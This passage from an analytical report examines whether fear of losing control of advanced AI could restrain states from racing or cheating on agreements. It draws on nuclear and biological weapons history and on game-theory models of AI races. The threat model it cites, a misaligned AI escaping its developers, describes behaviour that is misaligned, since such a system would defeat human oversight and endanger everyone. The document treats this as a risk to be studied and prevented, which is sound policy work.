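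*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the safety of particle accelerators, notes that Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg cite Bravo as an example of an incomplete model. Such errors matter most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment is perfectly safe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The real risk is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's reported limit.

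Bravo's planners had partly prepared for a larger explosion than they expected. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the designers had calculated before the test that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons, though they did not expect it. The task force used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most likely yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had aircraft keep a distance based on an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

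The planners did much worse at predicting fallout. Bravo exploded on a reef, and the debris carried radioactivity down onto inhabited atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the expected yield, because the cloud would still have been enormous. The authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. Fallout also landed on 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September. The United States had set up the danger area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. After Bravo, it made the area ten times larger.

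The task force carried out five more tests by mid-May. It canceled two others, mainly because Bravo's success had made one design obsolete and another test had shown that a second would not work. When the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to all nuclear tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, rejected the idea. According to the National Security Archive, they argued that the Soviet Union could erase America's lead by breaking an agreement to stop. Most of Bravo's victims were foreigners, so the accident put little pressure on the United States to stop for its own sake.

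By the early 1960s, scientists had found radioactive strontium from nuclear test fallout in American children's teeth, and public alarm helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, which the treaty allowed, so they avoided most of the danger from fallout and kept developing new weapons.

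A state worried about its own AI would presumably seek a similar compromise, such as running the system only inside a sealed data center. But a bomb's fuel limits the size of its explosion, and the designers who misjudged the Bravo test survived to correct their model. A state that lost control of a powerful AI system might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists calculated that a nuclear war could also devastate the country that started it, even if its enemy never fired back. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) summarizes their finding, known as TTAPS after their initials. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, making much of the earth's surface far colder for months and causing harvests to fail in the attacker's country as well as the victim's.

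American government scientists took nuclear winter seriously. Portside (2024) reports that a 1983 study at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that a full-scale nuclear war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. In February 1984 a Pentagon agency warned of "atmospheric trauma", according to the National Security Archive (2022), and President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". A more cautious 1986 report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, describes the theory as plausible but very uncertain, because nobody knew which targets a war would hit, how much smoke the fires would make, or how well the computer models represented the atmosphere.

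In Washington, the administration responded to the theory of nuclear winter mostly with more research, including a joint program among government laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a study for the Pentagon that considered what the theory might mean for strategy and targeting, but the study did not become official policy. In March 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that the findings supported existing policies, including new weapons and missile defense. New models in 1986 predicted milder cooling, which gave officials another reason to wait. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere, and Johns Hopkins APL finds that government interest has remained low.

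The Soviet reaction is harder to judge. In an American intelligence assessment of December 1984, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, analysts acknowledged that they knew what Soviet leaders said in public but not what those leaders believed. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. In a Retro Report documentary, the physicist Frank von Hippel says Mikhail Gorbachev testified that nuclear winter had increased his concern about the arms race. Gorbachev later agreed to large cuts, but he also had a weak economy and wanted better relations with the West, so nobody can say how much the theory contributed.

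The climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon renewed the argument in 2012. They wrote that a nuclear attack by the United States or Russia could be suicidal even if the other side did not retaliate, and called this "self-assured destruction". By their calculations, even a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs could make the world colder than in the Little Ice Age and threaten its food supply. They wanted arsenals small enough that using them could not endanger most of humanity.

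If Robock and Toon are right about nuclear winter, an attacker should hesitate even when it expects no retaliation. But American and Soviet leaders did expect retaliation, so an attack already looked disastrous to them and nuclear winter gave them little extra reason to hold back. The theory also gave them no strong reason to disarm, since a state can keep thousands of warheads it hopes never to fire, and only using them in large numbers would cause a nuclear winter. A misaligned AI system, however, might escape as soon as its developers ran it, so leaders who feared that would have a reason not to build it. The weak response to nuclear winter is therefore only limited evidence that leaders would ignore a similar warning about AI.

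### Nixon and biological weapons

The United States completely gave up one kind of weapon that might have harmed its user. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years the country destroyed its stockpile and kept only defensive research. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he ended the program just as 25 years of work had succeeded.

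In public, Nixon emphasized the danger, saying that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The private papers put more weight on the weapons' military value. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review that spring, and in October officials prepared notes on it for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. The notes, in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, describe the weapons' value for deterrence or retaliation as "doubtful at best" and their effectiveness and controllability as questionable. Most agencies already agreed that the country should keep only defensive research, though the officials warned that the Joint Chiefs might want to keep some weapons.

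The two objections overlap. A weapon whose effects depend on wind and weather may harm the side that uses it, and a commander cannot plan a battle around it for the same reason. Fear of a runaway epidemic probably mattered less than Nixon's speech suggests, because most of the diseases in the American arsenal, such as anthrax and tularemia, do not readily spread from person to person, and toxins cannot spread that way.

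Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the biologist Matthew Meselson with the ban on toxins. Meselson had also warned officials that biological weapons could become a cheap way for poorer countries to kill on a huge scale. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it stood to lose more than it gained if biological weapons spread. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

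The same review led to a different policy on chemical weapons. Nixon promised not to use them first but kept a stockpile for retaliation, which officials thought might deter a chemical attack without relying on nuclear weapons. This suggests that a weapon's usefulness mattered a lot, but doesn't prove it, because chemical weapons are also easier to control than living organisms.

The United States also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, and it could easily reverse the decision. According to Kissinger's notes, the country could quickly resume production if it kept its research and its existing factory. Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and Soviet leaders were deciding to expand their own program at about that time. He could take that risk because he had another way to deter a biological attack. A government that believed AI would bring a decisive advantage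 would have no other way to deter a rival that built it first.

### When danger led to restraint

| Case | Danger that leaders saw to their own country | Advantage they expected | What the danger changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Almost none, after the calculations | Very large | Physicists checked the risk before the test |
| Castle Bravo | Small at first, because most victims were foreigners | Large | A bigger danger area, then underground testing |
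| Nuclear winter | Possibly catastrophic, but only if someone used the weapons | Large for deterrence | More research |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Small | It contributed to a complete ban |

The only weapon that a government gave up entirely was one it expected to gain little from. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the harm ratio rises as the prize shrinks, so even a moderate fear can be enough to deter a state. But for the same reason, Nixon's decision is weak evidence of how a state would act if it expected AI to bring it a decisive advantage.

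In none of the four cases did a state decide to stop pursuing a weapon that offered a large advantage but seriously endangered its own country. The cases don't clearly refute the argument for restraint either, because in none of them did leaders accept a high risk that simply building or testing a weapon would destroy their own country. Four cases is also a small sample, and three of them mainly concern decisions by one government. They are more useful as a guide to what officials try first. When a valuable weapon looked dangerous, officials asked scientists to study the danger, took precautions and kept the weapon.

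A government that feared losing control of a covert AI project would probably also start by studying the danger or trying to contain it while the work continued. Study was enough before the Trinity test because the danger turned out not to exist, and moving nuclear tests underground worked because rock contained most of the fallout. If the danger from AI is real and the project has no reliable way to contain it, the same approach could lead a state to continue when it should stop.

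## Whether shared fear alone can keep two states from cheating

In the weapons cases, one government usually decided for itself about one weapon. An agreement on AI depends on two governments, and each has to worry about the other's honesty as well as the technology. If both seriously fear losing control of advanced AI, their restraint might be self-enforcing, meaning that each side would prefer to keep it as long as the other did, even without outside punishment. Whether this happens depends on which of two games, in the game theory sense, the governments are playing.

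### Two games

In both games, each state chooses whether to comply with the capability limit or cheat in secret, without knowing what the other has chosen. The first is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman use the following numbers, with state A's payoff first in each cell:

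| Trust dilemma | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A cheats | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 10 by complying and only 2 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets nothing by complying and 1 by cheating. Each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual compliance. (Katzke and Futerman print the numbers in the two mixed cells the other way round. Read in the usual order, their table would make complying the better choice whatever the rival did, which is not the game they describe.)

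Raising the payoff for cheating alone from 2 to 12 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A cheats | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both cheat and get 1 each, although each could have had 10 if neither had cheated. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival won't cheat still gains by cheating.

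The games differ in whether a state gains more from secretly building alone than from mutual restraint. If it does, fear alone is not enough to prevent cheating, and the agreement needs penalties. If it doesn't, each state mainly needs assurance that the other is complying.

That assurance may not have to be strong. If A thinks B will comply with probability p, complying is worth 10p in the trust dilemma and cheating is worth 1 + p, so A complies if p is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above one half. Katzke and Futerman argue that mutual restraint is so much better than a race that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They think it would mostly establish some initial trust, which would grow as the states saw each other keeping the agreement.

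Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that a state could keep separate from its other military computing. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power.

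The paper's low payoff for cheating reflects the danger of war and of domestic tyranny as well as loss of control. The paper even suggests that the prospect of war with a rival that discovers the project "may be enforcement enough". But war is a punishment, even if no treaty provides for it. A state confident of staying hidden would discount that threat, and might then value being the only cheater at more than 10.

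### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries without assuming how large the danger is. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The winner receives A, and the other country receives B, a smaller benefit from adopting the technology later. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse and war as well as loss of control.

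Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c. If c is larger, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

The table shows an example with made-up values. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone is 2.4.

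| Choices | Payoffs if c is 1 | Payoffs if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| One accelerates (its payoff first) | 7.4, 2.6 | 5.4, 0.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

In the model, a country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains if the cost is 1 but loses if it is 3. So the model does not show that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, despite the paper's title. Katzke and Futerman agree with Abraham and colleagues on the logic but assume a different level of danger.

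The temptation to accelerate is limited in this model because a country that does not accelerate still has a chance of winning. Even if accelerating guaranteed victory, the country would gain only half the difference between winning and losing. If accelerating brought a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the game would be a coordination game whenever the catastrophe was more than five times as bad as that difference. A covert project under an agreement is more tempting because the alternative is to have no advanced AI system at all.

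The model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore adds no danger by joining in, so it always does, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues note that the results could change if a second accelerated program increased the risk. They also assume that the two countries agree on the size of the danger, but the American and Chinese governments may not.

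In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds danger to a competitive model and likewise finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

### How much risk it takes to change the game

Developers' behavior doesn't show which game they are in, because people can race hard for a prize that is not worth having. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good for a developer, even from a selfish point of view.

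*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of losing control must be before building superintelligence is no longer worthwhile. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side either keeps control and dominates the other, or loses control and brings disaster on both. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at the break-even risk calculated earlier for a state that faces no penalty and has a compliant rival, which is 10 percent if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good.

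*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, but if a rival secretly builds superintelligence and controls it, retaliation comes too late. The essay quotes Ash as saying that deterrence fails unless the risk of doom is "well north of 50%". It responds that a 50 percent threshold would be right only if the harm from disaster were no greater than the benefit of winning. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold.

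That answer is correct about which game the states are playing, but Ash's worry still applies when a state has to decide whether to trust its rival. The next table, calculated for this report from the essay's payoffs, shows how sure a state must be that its rival is complying before it prefers to comply too. In these payoffs, disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good.

| Risk of losing control | Defeat as bad as winning is good | Defeat as bad as disaster |
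|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% sure | 98% sure |
| 20% | 44% sure | 80% sure |
| 50% | 11% sure | 38% sure |

When the risk is just above the threshold, an agreement is possible in theory, but a small doubt would destroy it. An agreement can survive much more doubt when the risk is well above the threshold, but a government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction needs a lot of assurance even at a 20 percent risk.

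Leopold Aschenbrenner objects, in a passage the essay also quotes, that governments will understand the prize as soon as they understand the danger, so a race to break out of the agreement would be too tempting. If they see both as ten times larger, the ratio of disaster to prize stays the same, and so does the threshold. Greater awareness of AI therefore supports restraint only if it raises the perceived danger proportionally more than the perceived prize.

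### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds" that two states can be in, depending on how bad they think uncontrolled superintelligence would be. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing assurance that the other will. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the one behind it races.

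For evenly matched states, the two thresholds calculated earlier from their formulas separate the first three worlds. The states race below the lower one, need trust between the two, and pause regardless above the higher one. The table compares that case with the others that Roussel and colleagues plot, with harm in multiples of the value of a safe win:

| Case | Harm above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Harm above which it pauses even if its rival races |
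|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes restraint easier, because it makes a state that neglects safety less likely to win. With more uncertainty, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent.

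Fear affects the states differently if one is well ahead. Suppose the contest is winner-takes-all with little uncertainty, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states race or both pause. The leader then pauses if the harm from losing control is more than about 1.4 times the value of a safe win, even if its rival races. The state behind pauses only if the harm is more than 3.6 times that value, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Between those two thresholds, only the leader pauses. Above the higher one, both pause, and they hardly need to trust each other, because the state behind can see that the leader has no reason to race.

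An agreement can therefore hold only if the state that is behind is more afraid of losing control than the state that is ahead. This is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, since China is behind and its leaders probably take the danger more seriously than President Trump does.

These results depend on how the model defines "pausing". A state that pauses takes no risk of losing control and may still win, so it resembles a very careful developer more than a state that has given up superintelligence. The model also includes only the risk that the winner takes.

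Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is growing, which would move the world toward a stable moratorium. Much of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the founding of the American AI Safety Institute. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the American evidence since then gives their claim much weaker support.

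### Whether the two sides' risks add up

If a state believes its rival is already cheating, its own project might add to the danger or make no difference. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows that which of these is true can change the game the two states are playing. At an AI safety meeting Conitzer attended, some people described the choice to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor, as a prisoner's dilemma. Others disagreed, including Geoffrey Irving, who estimated the risk of extinction at 50 percent.

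Conitzer sets the benefit of starting the process at 1 for the party that starts it and 0 for the other. Both parties suffer the expected damage, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If the two processes' risks add up, starting both doubles the expected damage.

If the two parties' risks add up and the expected damage is 0.75, a party that starts alone gains 0.25, but each loses 0.5 if both start, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the expected damage is 1.5, a party that starts alone loses 0.5, and a party that joins a rival who has already started raises its own loss from 1.5 to 2. Each party then holds back whatever the other does, and the agreement needs neither trust nor punishment.

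Conitzer then supposes that such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and that nobody knows which, so a second process adds no risk. With an expected damage of 1.5, the game becomes a stag hunt. Each party would rather hold back if the other does, but if the rival has started, a party that holds back loses 1.5, while one that joins in loses only 0.5 because it at least gets the benefit.

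He thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. The next table extends his game to a case where a second process adds half as much damage as the first, and shows the levels of expected damage that produce each game.

| Extra damage from a second process | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Restraint best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Above 1 | Never |
| Half as much as the first | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
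| As much as the first | 0.5 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

(At levels of damage below all of these ranges, both parties prefer that everyone go ahead.)

Whether fear deters a state therefore depends on the source of the danger as well as its size. If present alignment methods can't work on superintelligence, both projects will fail, and a state that is sure its rival is building has little reason to hold back. If failures come from mistakes particular to each project, such as a skipped test or a warning that never reached the operators, a second project adds danger. The older secret programs suggest that a covert project would add some. That gives a fearful state a reason to hold back even when it suspects its rival is building, provided the rival's system would not already have decided the outcome.

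Conitzer compares the version without added risk to two neighbors in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Each enjoys candles, but a single candle could burn down the whole house. If one neighbor lights candles anyway, the other may as well too. He finds it strange that anyone would end up in this position, but suggests it could happen gradually, if both were used to lighting candles too small to be dangerous and then only large ones were available. AI developers are likewise used to pushing ahead with weaker systems. An agreement could help simply by leading each side to expect restraint from the other, though that would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

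### Going a little past the limit

In all these models, a state has only two choices. Real states could exceed a limit by any amount, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that adding an intermediate option would make their model more realistic.

This gap matters to a July 2026 dispute over Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American and Chinese agreement. One participant thought that governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would probably not want covert projects. Another replied that fear would only lower the limit they agreed on, and that each would still gain by secretly going a little past it, because the cheater would keep the whole advantage while both countries shared the danger.

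The following illustration, which is original to this report, works through that objection. Let x be how far a state exceeds the limit, as a fraction of the distance to a decisive advantage. The violation gains the state x, measured in multiples of the full prize, and adds x² to the risk of losing control. D is what losing control would cost the state, also in multiples of the prize. The violation is worth:

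Value = x − D·x²

Each small increase in the violation x brings the same gain, but the danger it adds grows in proportion to x. The state does best at x = 1/(2D), where the added gain equals the added danger, and its net gain is 1/(4D).

| | D = 5 | D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violation | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Added risk of losing control | 1% | 0.01% |
| Value of the violation | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Value after a fixed cost of 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.015 |

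A state that fears the technology ten times as much still cheats, but by a tenth as much. If two states with a D of 5 both do this, their advantages cancel out, each faces the danger from two projects, and each ends up 0.1 worse off than if both had complied. They are in a prisoner's dilemma over small violations, even though neither would gamble on a large one.

A modest penalty can deter the more fearful state from cheating. Any secret program carries some burdens whatever its size, such as creating a cover story and trusting people who might defect. If these amount to a penalty of 0.02, the state with a D of 50 complies but the state with a D of 5 still cheats. With the penalty of 0.2 used in the earlier worked example, a 10 percent chance of discovery would produce the same expected penalty of 0.02. The less fearful state would comply only if the chance were above 25 percent. A state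 that fears the technology more therefore needs less punishment to stay within the limit.

This works only if the penalty also applies to small violations. Small projects will probably be harder for inspectors to detect, just as small data centers are harder to find in satellite images. If the expected penalty were 0.2x instead of a fixed 0.02, both states would cheat 20 percent less than with no penalty, but neither would stop.

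### Replies to the objection

One reply is that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. In the illustration, honor acts as a fixed penalty for cheating, so a modest amount of it could restrain a fearful state. But as the critic pointed out, the restraint then no longer comes from fear alone. Honor is also unreliable, as the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention showed.

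The illustration also assumes that the first steps past the limit are almost free of risk, which a state may not know. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a sharp threshold lies between the limit and a decisive advantage, equally likely at any point, and that crossing it means losing control. A violation of 0.01 then adds a risk of 0.1 percent. For a state with a D of 50, the expected loss is 0.05 and the gain is only 0.01, so it complies even without a penalty. For a state with a D of 5, the gain from each step is twice the expected loss, so it continues until it has a decisive advantage or loses control. This kind of uncertainty makes small violations unattractive, so a state either complies fully or risks losing control to pursue a decisive advantage.

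A state would be much less uncertain about the danger of exceeding the limit if the limit had a wide safety margin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, for example, sets its limit below DeepSeek-R1, which people have used since January 2025 without losing control of it. A government could be confident that repeating that training run was safe. A cautious limit protects against honest mistakes about where the danger begins, but it also lets a cheater exceed it without much fear.

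Small violations may not be worth much, however. In the illustration, even a tiny step brings a proportional share of the prize, but a state slightly ahead of its rivals may be no closer to dominating them. A violation is worth more than its danger only if x is less than 1/D. For a state with a D of 5, that means a violation that covers less than a fifth of the distance to a decisive advantage. If steps that small bring no advantage, the state has no reason to cheat. Rodriguez and Cox, in a 2026 summary of Plan A, write that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That applies to Plan A because it lets open projects continue, but under an agreement that stopped them, a covert project would not have to keep up with anyone.

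Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) gives a reason to think a small breach could bring a large advantage. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A cheater could become far more capable almost at once by using all the forbidden algorithms. Forethought warns that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week.

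The possibility of a leap to superintelligence in a week would be a grave weakness in the agreement, but such a leap is not a small and safe violation. It would leave almost no time for safety work, so a state that feared losing control would have strong reason to fear it. The critic's objection depends on violations that are both valuable and safe. The most likely examples would give a state an advantage well short of dominance, such as an AI system slightly better than its rival's at finding weaknesses in military networks. Fear of losing control would do little to prevent these violations, and a series of them could eventually add up to a significant lead.

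Plan A's designers do not rely on fear to prevent cheating. According to *Introducing Plan A*, they want an agreement that would benefit each side even if the other tried as hard as it could to cheat. A reader's comment on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out the plan, explains how fear might support an agreement at first but later fail. The reader imagines that both governments have learned to run superintelligence on too little computing power for the other to detect. Each would then have to refuse out of fear of its own system, knowing that the other might secretly go ahead. The reader thinks such restraint is possible but calls it "a significantly higher bar" than the fear needed to make the agreement work until then.

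## How rivalry, timing and information change the result

In the previous section's games, two equal states each choose once, at the same time, without observing each other. Real states may be far from equal, can change course, and watch each other as closely as they can. In models that add these features, learning how strong a rival is can make a race more dangerous, while learning that the rival is holding back usually makes restraint easier. Inspectors under an agreement mainly look for evidence that each side is holding back.

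### Knowing how strong the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity described earlier. When μ is large, capability matters more than willingness to take risks.

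With two teams, the safety level each chooses depends on what it knows:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e), so weak teams take the most risk.
- If both know everything, the stronger team wins and chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. At that level, the weaker team would gain nothing by taking more risk to overtake it.

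The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these choices.

| Enmity (e) | Weight of ability (μ) | No capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by being reckless, because it is unlikely to win otherwise, and two teams that know they are close cut safety to stay ahead of each other. Knowing both capabilities is sometimes worse than knowing only one's own, but in the third row it is safer, because a team that doesn't much mind losing will not cut safety very far to catch a leader.

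These results rely on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a rule that leaves room for luck. Two states have the same choices and payoffs as before, but if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. A competitor with a lead of 0.5 wins 73 percent of the time if m is 2 and 99 percent if m is 10.

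Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. The next table shows both cases, calculated from the paper's payoffs, for states with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capability. The gap in the last column is 1, the amount of performance a state gives up by taking full precautions.

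| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of disaster, equal states | Chance of disaster, one state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |

In the top row, the leading state takes full precautions, and nearly all the danger comes from the chance that the reckless state behind it wins by luck. On average across all possible gaps between the states, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the same findings, concludes that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information holds only in such races.

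A false belief that the race is close can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

In both models every team races, and none can agree to stop. A covert project, by contrast, knows its own progress and believes its rival is staying at the capability limit. Its lead grows every month, which lets it take more precautions under Armstrong and colleagues' formula. This supports the earlier conclusion that a hidden project might be more careful than an open racer, but it also makes cheating more attractive. If the state suspects that its rival also has a covert project, it knows only its own capability, and a project that thinks it is weak has reason to gamble.

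### When the rival will move anyway

Fear of a shared catastrophe might seem certain to slow a race if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect at all. In his model, two states compete to deploy human-level AI with a prize of V. The system is aligned with probability π. If it isn't, both states suffer a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. Deployment costs I, and the state that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

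Moving first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Suppose the prize is 10, deployment costs 1, the chance of alignment is 80 percent, and the loser gets nothing. If the loss from catastrophe, D, is 10, moving first is worth 5 and coming second is worth −2. If D is 100, the figures are −13 and −20. Moving first is better by 7 in both cases.

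Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which a state deploys even though it expects a net loss from deploying. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the region covers every prize between 1.25 and 26.25. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region because it raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile in itself, but not the prize needed to start the race.

The result depends on the assumption that somebody is going to deploy. Tan says so openly, and contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries decide whether to race at all. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability q if this state holds back, and that nothing changes if neither deploys. Holding back is then worth −20q when catastrophe costs 100, so the state deploys only if it thinks the rival is more than 65 percent likely to. If catastrophe costs 1,000, that figure rises to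 96.5 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore does restrain a state that has even a modest chance of avoiding it by waiting. (These formulas count a safe victory by the rival as no worse than the status quo. A state that dreaded defeat would need more assurance.)

So the suicide region describes states reasonably well only once they have stopped believing in an agreement. In Tan's model, as in the earlier example of leaders who thought racing was the safer choice, fear speeds up the race if a state trusts its own AI more than its rival's.

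Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the rival is still years from success, because the leader then has time to work on safety. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a state that sees its rival about to win may launch an unsafe system of its own. He suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. If the share were half, neither state would have a reason to hurry. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share it, so this would work much better between companies under one government than between great powers.

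### Pausing near the danger line, racing far past it

In Tan's model, deployment ends the game. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can speed up or slow down at any time, and each immediately sees what the other does. Safety research moves a threshold forward at a steady speed g, slower than AI can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can strike at any moment, even during a pause, because existing systems remain dangerous.

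Each company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with "pacing", in which both companies advance only as fast as safety does. If the danger is the same however far past the threshold the companies go, the results depend on how the yearly rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium (neither company gains by changing course alone) and permanent pacing is not.
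- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the growth the companies give up if they slow down together, and the upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up if it slows down alone. If α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety advances half as fast as AI can, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year. Between these cutoffs, the companies are in something like a trust dilemma.

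Two tied companies pause until safety catches up if they are slightly past the threshold, but race on if they are far past it. In that case, waiting would leave them exposed to disaster for years without any growth, and the distant reward of reaching safety no longer justifies it. When one company is ahead, the one behind always races, and the leader either waits for it or races on to keep its lead. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before either side has gone far beyond what it can control.

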